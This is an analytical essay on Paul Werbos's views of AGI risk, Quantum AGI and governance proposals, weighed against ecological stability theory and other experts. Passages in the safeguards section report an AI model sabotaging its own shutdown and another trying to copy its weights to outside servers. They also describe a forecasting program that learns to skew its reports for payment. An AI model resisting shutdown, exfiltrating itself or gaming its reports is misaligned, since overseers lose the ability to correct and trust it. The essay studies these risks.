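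People also disagree about how soon AGI could matter. In *Brief summary of deep debate on how serious are the threats* (Werbos, 2022), Werbos describes discussing this on World Futures Day in 2022 with Vint Cerf, who helped design the basic protocols of the internet. Cerf gave an overview of internet policy, which generally assumes that dangerous AGI is far away. Werbos answered that technology was changing far more than most decision-makers knew. When Cerf mentioned problems in object recognition that neural networks couldn't handle, Werbos said that the second level of his 2014 roadmap already dealt with them and that China was actively developing it. Cerf asked for tangible examples, and Werbos cited a paper, but his summary doesn't include Cerf's opinion of it.

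Other experts have since moved closer to Werbos's view on timing. In the 2023 study, Geoffrey Hinton said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less, and perhaps only five. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI might arrive within a decade. These forecasts are about when AGI might arrive, not whether it would be unstable if connected to the IoT.

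### Do complex systems usually collapse?

Werbos compares the present upheaval to the changes in May's book *Stability and Complexity in Model Ecosystems*, which Werbos says led to "species extinction in most cases". May had published the central result in a short 1972 paper, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* He showed that complexity makes randomly assembled systems less stable, although many ecologists had believed that it made ecosystems more stable.

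Imagine S species at an equilibrium, with their numbers holding steady. C is the probability that any two of them interact, and σ measures how strong the interactions are. The effects are random and average out to zero. Each species also regulates itself, so that its numbers tend to return to normal at a rate of 1. As the ecologist Stefano Allesina explains, the system is almost surely stable if

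σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable above that threshold. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, gives the reason. Any small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each with its own rate of growth or decay. With self-regulation alone, every pattern would decay at a rate of 1. Random interactions spread these rates over a disk of radius σ√(SC), so once the radius passes 1, some patterns grow.

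If σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, σ√(SC) is 0.95 for 100 species, so the system is probably stable. For 200 species it is 1.34, so the system is probably unstable. The threshold is about 111 species. Size alone does not determine stability, since reducing σ to 0.22 would make even the 200-species system stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) also explains that stability depends on the average number of interactions per species, here 10 or 20, rather than the number of species. Billions of devices could therefore be stable if each affected only a few others, and only weakly. However, the notes also show that uneven networks are less stable, which supports Werbos's argument, since a few cloud companies and platforms are linked to an enormous number of devices.

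It's reasonable to apply this mathematics outside ecology. Researchers have already used it for banks and other socio-economic networks, according to *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems*. But Werbos draws a problematic conclusion from it.

A system is unstable in May's sense if it doesn't return to the same equilibrium after a tiny disturbance. It might lose species, but it might also settle into a different state or go round in cycles. *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet* (2026) rejects May's test because the numbers of predators and prey can rise and fall around an unstable equilibrium. The paper also cites an earlier finding that supports Werbos better, which is that a random ecosystem's chance of persisting falls exponentially as its diversity grows. But an ecosystem that fails to persist may lose only some of its species, and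 Werbos doesn't explain why humanity would be one of them.

Real networks also differ from random ones. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that the more complex ones were no less stable. They then shuffled the webs to remove one feature at a time. The most important feature was that real webs have many weak interactions and few strong ones. When they replaced this pattern with a bell curve, complexity became destabilizing again, as May had predicted. The webs were small, with 6 to 54 species, and the data did not cover self-regulation. The test also covered only small disturbances, so a network could pass it and still collapse after a large shock.

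A network's structure can make it more or less stable. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* proves that predator–prey links stabilize a network while competition destabilizes it, and that a preponderance of weak interactions can make predator–prey networks less stable, which is hard to reconcile with the food-web data. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, found that even among competitors, complexity is stabilizing if the effects of species on each other grow faster with density than their effects on themselves, and destabilizing in the opposite case. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, found that dividing a network into tightly connected compartments sometimes makes it moderately more stable, while the opposite arrangement can make it much less stable.

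The outcome therefore depends on how people wire the IoT, and Werbos gives no estimate of σ, C or anything similar for it. He does have a decent reply, which is that food webs have had thousands of years to lose their unstable arrangements, while people are putting the IoT together in a few decades. In To Save the World's *Episode 428 Our Future*, he warned of disaster if the internet keeps evolving randomly. But engineers don't connect power stations at random, and they install circuit breakers and firewalls to stop failures from spreading. May's work is a good reason to design the network carefully, but it isn't evidence that the network will probably kill us.

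### Why inaction and competition could both fail

Werbos compares doing nothing to standing "like a frozen deer" in front of a truck. In *Terrible news on out of control AI* (2021), he calls the loss of control over AI and the Internet of Things "a certainty", because political and economic competition guarantees that someone will deploy ever more intelligent systems. He doesn't think keeping them simple would help. NSF and NASA once studied plans to develop the moon with hordes of "artificial metal cockroaches", clever enough to survive and dominate but not refined enough to benefit people. He sees current AI deployment as similar or worse.

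Werbos's objection to market competition uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two companies can each test a new system carefully or rush its release. Each gains 3 if both test and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gains more by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and gain 1, although both would prefer to have tested and gained 3.

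Werbos is correct that competition can lead sensible people to an outcome that nobody wants, and AI companies racing each other are an obvious candidate. But he exaggerates when he calls Nash equilibrium "another term for war of all against all", because some Nash equilibria are very useful, such as everybody driving on the right.

Werbos's favourite example, the US electricity market, suggests a solution. By his account, deregulation of the industry led to the Enron disaster, and researchers then redesigned the market. Central computers now set each generator's output every five to fifteen minutes, using inputs from a vast number of independent participants. They manage about 70% of the electricity sold in the country. Werbos, who ran the NSF program behind this research for several years, concludes that markets are "necessary but not sufficient".

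This is probably the best evidence in his case that people can repair a dangerous network. It also makes Quantum AGI look less necessary, because the grid operators repaired theirs with ordinary computers and better rules. Werbos answers that the present system mostly optimizes one moment at a time, without foresight, and that a world run this way could drift into war or climate disaster.

### Needles and mines

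Survival, Werbos says, is a "highly nonconvex" problem, full of false peaks. He compares it to finding a needle in a haystack and to crossing a minefield. The following illustration is not his own. Imagine ten policies in a row, with these values:

2, 3, 4, 3, 1, −100, 1, 2, 9, 2

A climber who starts at the left and accepts only improvements goes from 2 to 3 to 4 and stops. The best policy is worth 9, but the path to it crosses a mine worth −100. The best policy is the needle, which would be much harder to find among a million policies than among ten.

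If somebody knew all ten numbers, a laptop could pick the 9 immediately. Real decisions are hard partly because there are so many options. Just a hundred yes-or-no choices produce about 10^30 possible policies, and a faster search would help there. But nobody knows where the mines are, and it isn't safe to step on one to find out. A faster search won't avoid them without a value function J that already gives the sixth policy a terrible score, and J can only be as good as the model of the world behind it.

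Werbos would reply that quantum hardware improves the model too, since training a network is a search for the weights that give the smallest error. That's fair, but if the data contain no sign of the −100, even a perfect search will miss it.

### How Quantum AGI is supposed to work

Werbos describes his 2022 journal paper as a more advanced roadmap than the 2014 one, leading up to Quantum AGI. As drpauljohn explains it, the idea is to start with hardware that finds the minimum or maximum of a function. That hardware would then improve prediction and decision-making, the two kinds of learning that depend on such searches.

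The physics comes from David Deutsch of Oxford, who devised the theory of the universal quantum computer. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit can be in a superposition of both, so 20 of them can represent about a million combinations at once. Deutsch thinks of these combinations as parallel universes. Werbos asks us to imagine a million Schrödinger's cats searching a million gopher holes, one cat per hole, to find the deepest "a million times faster than one-at-a-time search".

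We can't learn what every cat found, because measuring a superposition gives only one result, at random. A quantum algorithm therefore first has to make the right answer more likely than the others. When a problem has no structure to exploit, the best possible algorithm on a standard quantum computer takes roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. Searching a million holes would take about a thousand steps, which is a thousandfold speedup rather than a millionfold one.

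Werbos wants a different kind of machine, based on what he calls thermal quantum annealing. In ordinary annealing, a metal cools slowly and its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. Engineers can set up a quantum device so that its lowest-energy state is the answer to a problem, and D-Wave sells machines based on this idea. Werbos objects that D-Wave's design conserves energy too strictly. His machine would let energy leak away so that bad answers disappear.

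In a February 2024 post, Werbos explains this with a state that changes over time as exp(ikt). If k is a real number, the state oscillates without shrinking. If k = a + ib, with b above zero, its size falls as exp(−bt). With b equal to 1 per second, about 0.005% remains after ten seconds. The hard part is making the wrong answers fade while the right one survives, when nobody knows which is which. Physical cooling doesn't guarantee this. Glass, for example, gets stuck in a disordered arrangement well above its lowest energy.

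The same post goes much further, describing a "Quantum Annealing of Things" that would put a whole aircraft into superposition and let its controller select a future without a crash. Nobody has put anything close to that size into controlled superposition.

### Would it help?

The evidence for thermal quantum annealing is thin. In *Seeing the Sky*, his abstract for the 2026 AI Summit at Óbuda University, Werbos claims "Millions-Fold More Power" in the title and mentions "considerable evidence" that the method is general, but he gives no measurement to support the number. In 2024 he was relying on other people's simulations of special cases, and said the biggest obstacle was finding students who knew enough quantum physics to do the next steps. He has since received a patent that covers quantum decision-making, but patent examiners check whether an idea is new and don't usually need to see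 it working.

Quantum optimization in general has better support. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) also compare finding the best solution to finding a needle in a haystack. They report that for many types of problem, quantum algorithms need quadratically fewer steps to reach a solution of the same quality, and sometimes exponentially fewer. Neven runs Google's quantum AI laboratory, so he has a stake in the technology. They also describe the first AI-relevant algorithm on which, they say, a quantum computer beat classical supercomputers, but it was a physics calculation, not an optimization problem. The reported speedups make useful quantum optimizers plausible, but they don't show that Werbos's design would work or that survival depends on it.

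Two other participants in the Millennium Project's study doubted that quantum computing would much affect the control of AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI and heads the AI company SingularityNET, expected it to make AI much more intelligent, but thought that people could build superhuman AI without it and that the control problem would be about the same. Juan Del Ser of Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, expected more efficient computing and no effect on control. Neither was assessing Werbos's design, but Goertzel's remark that an AGI built to maximize a utility function "would probably kill everyone" applies to it directly, because Werbos defines AGI as that kind of machine.

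AI has also become very good at some needle-in-a-haystack problems without quantum hardware. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude runs on conventional chips. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So Werbos can't assume that hard searches require Quantum AGI.

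Mathematics is unusually well suited to search, though, because a computer can check a proof and a mathematician can discard a thousand bad ones with little harm. Nobody can check a plan for human survival that way before trying it, and if the plan fails, there might be no chance to try another. Werbos is right that this makes the problem much harder than anything AI has solved so far, but a quantum computer couldn't check the plan either.

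## What safeguards does Werbos propose, and would they work?

Werbos wants engineers to build protective rules into AGI, and governments to agree on treaties and a secure new internet platform. Many of the individual ideas are sensible, and other experts share some of them. But Werbos doesn't settle who would choose the machine's goals, and his plan requires people to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make one safe.

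Most of Werbos's proposals appear in the 2023 study by The Millennium Project, which grouped the views of its 55 contributors under 22 questions. Some contributors gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the researchers took the views of others from online statements. Werbos belongs to the organisation's Planning Committee and was one of nine people on the team behind the study.

The printed answers differ somewhat from the originals that Werbos (2023) posted on his blog, which follow a differently numbered list of questions. He wrote his treaty plan in reply to questions about international cooperation and governance, but the editors printed it under Question 5, which asks what values should come first.

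### Rules inside the machine

Question 3 asked what would keep a superintelligence from emerging against humanity's interest. Werbos answered that the outcome depends on:

- the utility function U, which defines what the system is built to want;
- the interface rules, which govern how it deals with people and other living things;
- the conflict-of-interest rules, which limit how payment and feedback can flow inside it.

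Under Werbos's definition of AGI, someone always has to supply U, the measure of what the system should maximize. In 2021 he wrote that anyone who installs a true AGI must hardwire either this measure or a system for working it out. He thinks people who try to avoid this choice still make it, but in a hidden form.

Werbos says less about the interface rules. They seem to include a way of registering human beings, so that the system doesn't treat them as just more objects on the network. Such a rule might, for example, let an AGI switch off a water heater to balance the power grid, but not a patient's ventilator.

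The conflict-of-interest rules are the most distinctive part of the design. Suppose an AGI runs a power grid and needs 100 megawatt-hours from one of two plants. Plant A charges $40 per megawatt-hour and plant B charges $60, so choosing A would save $2,000. A separate program forecasts how reliable each plant will be, and it earns 1% of the winning plant's sale, which is $40 from A or $60 from B. If the program learns from its earnings, it will gradually shift towards forecasts that make A look unreliable. The AGI then picks B, which is the right decision by its own U because it has no reason to doubt the forecast.

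Nobody programmed a fraud here, and a better U wouldn't have prevented it. A rule that rewarded forecasters only for accuracy might have prevented it, as long as the program didn't also supply the figures used to judge its accuracy.

Werbos calls such rules an "immune system" to go with the AGI's brain. He compares them to Sarbanes–Oxley, the US law that followed the Enron scandal and stops auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. He also presents them as a lesson from his work on unstable controllers. In *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs*, Werbos found that none of the established ways to train a critic could guarantee stability, even in linear problems without randomness. Some variants were always stable in those problems, but with randomness added they almost always learned the wrong values. So feedback inside a learning system needs careful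 rules. But this result covers only single controllers, and nobody has shown which rules would keep millions of programs and companies honest.

In his answer to Question 10 of the 2023 study, Werbos says that AGIs will have "COI type" hardwired rules. The printed version expands COI as "certificate of insurance", but he almost certainly meant "conflict of interest", so readers could easily miss this part of the plan. This reading is an inference, but his blog leaves the abbreviation unexpanded, his answer to Question 3 is about conflicts of interest, and he used COI for exactly these rules in 2020.

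### Are values useless if they exist only on paper?

Werbos thinks values that exist only as laws, regulations and wishes are no more useful than "painting happy faces on the outer skin of a killer drone". A learning system changes its behaviour to raise U. If a principle affects neither U nor the limits on what the system can do, it won't affect what the system learns. Others in the study made similar points. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, called the objective function AI's "steering wheel". Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted developers to embed values from the start instead of filtering out bad behaviour later.

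Tests of real models suggest that Werbos is only partly right. Werbos (2025) joined an email discussion, *Re: When AI Refuses to Die*, about an article by the law professor Nita Farahany. Farahany described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. The instruction helped a great deal, but a safeguard that fails 7% of the time is not reliable enough. Werbos's explanation is that language models output whatever serves their motivations and rarely reveal the U behind them. He believes engineers could design systems that are motivated to be honest, but that well-funded organisations dislike the costs and delays.

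The remark about happy faces also understates the importance of law. Sarbanes–Oxley is itself a law, and someone has to make companies install the right U. Werbos's own plan relies on treaties to do that.

### A treaty and a new internet

Werbos models the treaties on past disarmament talks. Countries would build up a series of enforceable agreements, connected to a new division for internet, AGI and IoT threats under the UN Security Council. The US and China would have to take part from the start because of their "unique capabilities and objective common interests". But both countries can veto Security Council decisions, so the new division could hardly enforce anything against either.

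The most urgent task in the plan is to specify a new hardware and software platform to serve as the backbone of the future internet, as TCP/IP, the basic set of communication rules, does today. The platform would include open tools for detecting backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to take control of a device. Werbos wants experts to develop the specification much as IEEE develops its technical standards. He says the process behind 5G mobile networks was neither open nor well vetted, and calls the resulting standards "woefully insecure".

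The editing changed Werbos's meaning here. In print, he asks for "acceptance by UN Security Agency" of the full development of Quantum AGI, but the UN has no such agency. On his blog, he asks the NSA, presumably the US National Security Agency, to accept the open use of certain computer-security technology, and he lists the development of Quantum AGI as a separate requirement.

In an earlier blog post, from January 2022, Werbos proposed a "caste system for apps", in which a few privileged programs would run on secure open systems and maintain the firewalls that keep the rest of the network stable. These programs would use direct readings from sensors instead of depending too much on what people tell them. The grid's AGI, for example, could check a forecast against meters at the plant. But the proposal is only an outline. Werbos called the platform "a huge research challenge" and said that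 some of his supporting files were not yet open.

Werbos (2023), in *Response Submitted to NSF/TIP request for guidance on new roadmap*, promotes Quantum AGI partly for security work and says it would make hardware backdoors detectable. Suppose a chip in a power station opens a circuit breaker when it receives one secret 64-bit code. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible codes, so a tester trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. An ideal quantum search would take only a few billion steps. However, the standard quantum search needs a full description of the circuit, and that description would omit a backdoor secretly added at the factory. Engineers can find some of these backdoors with ordinary methods, such as comparing images of the chip with the published design.

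Tests of AI models give some support to the general demand for better security. Farahany's article, which Werbos discussed by email, also described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trying to copy its own weights to outside servers without permission. Secure platforms could make such escapes harder and limit the damage. But an ordinary bug or a careless permission may be enough for an agent to escape, even without a planted backdoor. A secure platform also doesn't change what the agent is trying to do. If a model tries to escape during tests, it would be risky to assume that companies could safely test a superintelligence.

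### The cybersocial contract

In his answer to Question 8, Werbos describes the platform's specification as "in effect" a "cybersocial contract". It should make the whole system agile enough to deal with new threats and leave room for people to develop their highest potential. *Cybersocial Contract* (Werbos, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher John Locke and to the game theory of John von Neumann and Thomas Schelling, and gives the US Constitution as an example of an earlier contract. The new contract would have to include AGIs as players. Werbos wants people to reach it through a series of partial agreements, each closer to Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

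A contract can help the two companies from the earlier example, which both rushed their systems out although both would have gained more if both had tested. With a fine of 2 for rushing, a company that rushes alone ends up with 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by testing. If both rush, each ends up with −1 instead of 1, less than the 0 it would get by testing. Each company now does better by testing, whatever the other does. But inspectors have to catch more than half of the offences. If they catch exactly half, the average fine is 1 and a company does equally well by rushing or testing.

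Ben Goertzel doubts that inspectors could do this. He told the Millennium Project that people would sign treaties on AGI "and just not obey them". Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but AGI needs only computers, and fewer of them as the technology improves. Goertzel thinks governments could control AGI only through "1984-style fascist enforcement". He prefers decentralized AI that nobody owns, which would make Werbos's inspections even harder.

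### Who would choose the utility function?

Werbos wrote in 2021 that the system for determining utility is "crucial to the outcome". His best model is the redesigned electricity market, where algorithms, not the state, determine utility by using the participants' inputs, which they "add up". He wants to build on this example for the whole internet.

This works for electricity partly because everything there has a price. A system that adds up bids gives more weight to people with more money, and none to those who can't bid, such as future generations. Voting has problems too. Kenneth Arrow, an economist who briefly sat on Werbos's thesis committee, proved that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a few basic standards of fairness. Werbos's U is "cardinal", meaning it measures how strongly someone wants something, so Arrow's theorem need not apply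 to it. But somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and Werbos doesn't say who.

The choice would matter a great deal, because Werbos considers "a single global integrative market or platform" unavoidable. He answered Question 10, on whether people should give rights to AGIs, by asking whether people should persuade AGIs to give rights to humans and other living things. Goertzel would give AGIs rights once they can freely enter a social contract, but warned that they could copy themselves without limit and outvote everyone. A cybersocial contract with AGIs as players would also need a rule about such copying.

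Stuart Russell of Berkeley suggested leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that people would like a plan, making it worth 10, and a 20% chance that they would hate it, making it worth −20. If the machine goes ahead, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first and drops the plan when people object, the average is 8. A machine that is certain about its objective gains nothing by asking, and for the same reason may have no reason to let people switch it off.

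The argument depends on people judging the plan correctly, which they may not be able to do with a superintelligence's plans. Still, the idea is a useful addition to Werbos's design. His rules would allow, but don't require, engineers to hardwire a U that means "satisfy people's preferences, whatever they turn out to be".

### Build it or stop?

Werbos says that Quantum AGI "would already be an artificial super intelligence". The Millennium Project uses that term for a machine that has developed goals independently of humans. Because the builders of Quantum AGI would choose its U, Werbos presumably means only that it would be far more capable than people. Even so, others in the study want to prevent this kind of machine, at least until someone can show that it's safe.

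Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he had tried for ten years to align AI with human interests and had given up: "We don't know how to do it. We should stop." Russell wants proof that AI systems will remain beneficial as they become more capable. If that's too difficult, he would restrict AI to forms that allow such proofs, such as a system that only answers yes or no by sound reasoning. He also expects that computers will eventually have to refuse to run code that nobody can certify as safe, an idea close to Werbos's secure platform. But Werbos's own research shows how far we are from such proofs. In 1998, the stability theorems for adaptive controllers depended on very restrictive assumptions, even for linear systems.

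Werbos replies that inaction is worse, because governments and companies would keep deploying cruder systems while careful researchers waited. In 2021 he compared AGI development to riding a bicycle, where slowing down can make the rider less stable. This is a good argument against a pause that only careful people observe, but not against one that covers everybody, since that would stop the cruder systems too.

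A general pause would be hard to enforce. One anonymous contributor, who had retired from the OECD, thought it might eventually require destroying almost all computing capacity. But Werbos's plan has most of the same requirements. The US and China would have to agree, and inspectors would have to find secret projects, because a treaty to build a safe AGI doesn't stop a member from building an unsafe one. His plan also requires a superintelligence that behaves as intended. Its main advantage over a pause is that countries would get a more secure internet for joining, which might make a treaty easier to sign.

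Werbos also has the kind of stake in the answer that his own rules are meant to detect, because his patent covers part of the technology he says humanity must build. He has been open about this, and wrote in 2023 that he meant to use the patent to speed up the field.

### What became of the proposals

The Millennium Project used the 2023 answers to prepare a larger survey. According to the organisation's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. An overview on the organisation's website, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, lists 335 participants.

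Some of the survey results resemble Werbos's ideas. Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI was rated 9 or 10 out of 10 by 57% of respondents, and an agency agile enough to adapt as AGI changes by 56%. The recommendations also include secure infrastructure, lessons from disarmament treaties and software inside each AGI that would pause it after an unexpected action. But only 29% gave a 9 or 10 to continuous auditing through built-in software, which is closer to what Werbos has in mind. The ability to turn an AGI off when it breaks the rules had the most support, at 70%.

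Other results conflict with his views. The questions about licensing covered only nonmilitary AGI, while Werbos wanted to involve the Security Council. Under the recommendations, developers should respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, which Werbos had dismissed in his answer to Question 10 as unrelated to the real technology. None of the five governance models in the survey was his. No model was a clear favourite, as the share of participants who expected each one to be effective ranged from 41% to 51%.

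The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly then asked Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel included Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but not Werbos. In its 2025 report, the panel recommended a global AGI observatory, a certification system, a UN framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN AGI agency. The convention and the certification system overlap with Werbos's plan, but the recommendations don't include a Security Council division or Quantum AGI.

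Glenn's 2025 book on AGI governance brought the views of the 55 experts to new readers. Jaan Tallinn and Lan Xue praise the book in South Asia Foresight Network's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, though both had served on Glenn's panel. Glenn (2026) repeated the call for treaties in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*. In August, The Millennium Project (2026) released a 169-page report that combines the expert views and governance proposals with five scenarios for 2035. Werbos wrote none of the scenarios, though Goertzel wrote one.

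Werbos therefore had a place in the process, but the public record doesn't show that he changed its recommendations. Other contributors to the 2023 study also proposed treaties, audits and a UN agency, so the overlap with his proposals is weak evidence of his influence. The clearest sign of it is WORLDWISE, a proposed European research project. In 2025 Vidvuds Beldavs of the Riga Photonics Centre sent Werbos the project's prospectus and acknowledged that it drew on his work. At that point the project was still an application for funding.

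In June 2023 Werbos himself warned that a new UN agency on AI might be unable, on its own, to understand and develop the technology needed for survival. In April 2026 he still considered UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, essential, but his best hope was two new research centres that would combine the necessary disciplines. He suggested that Budapest and Virginia might be promising places if they could find great new partners.
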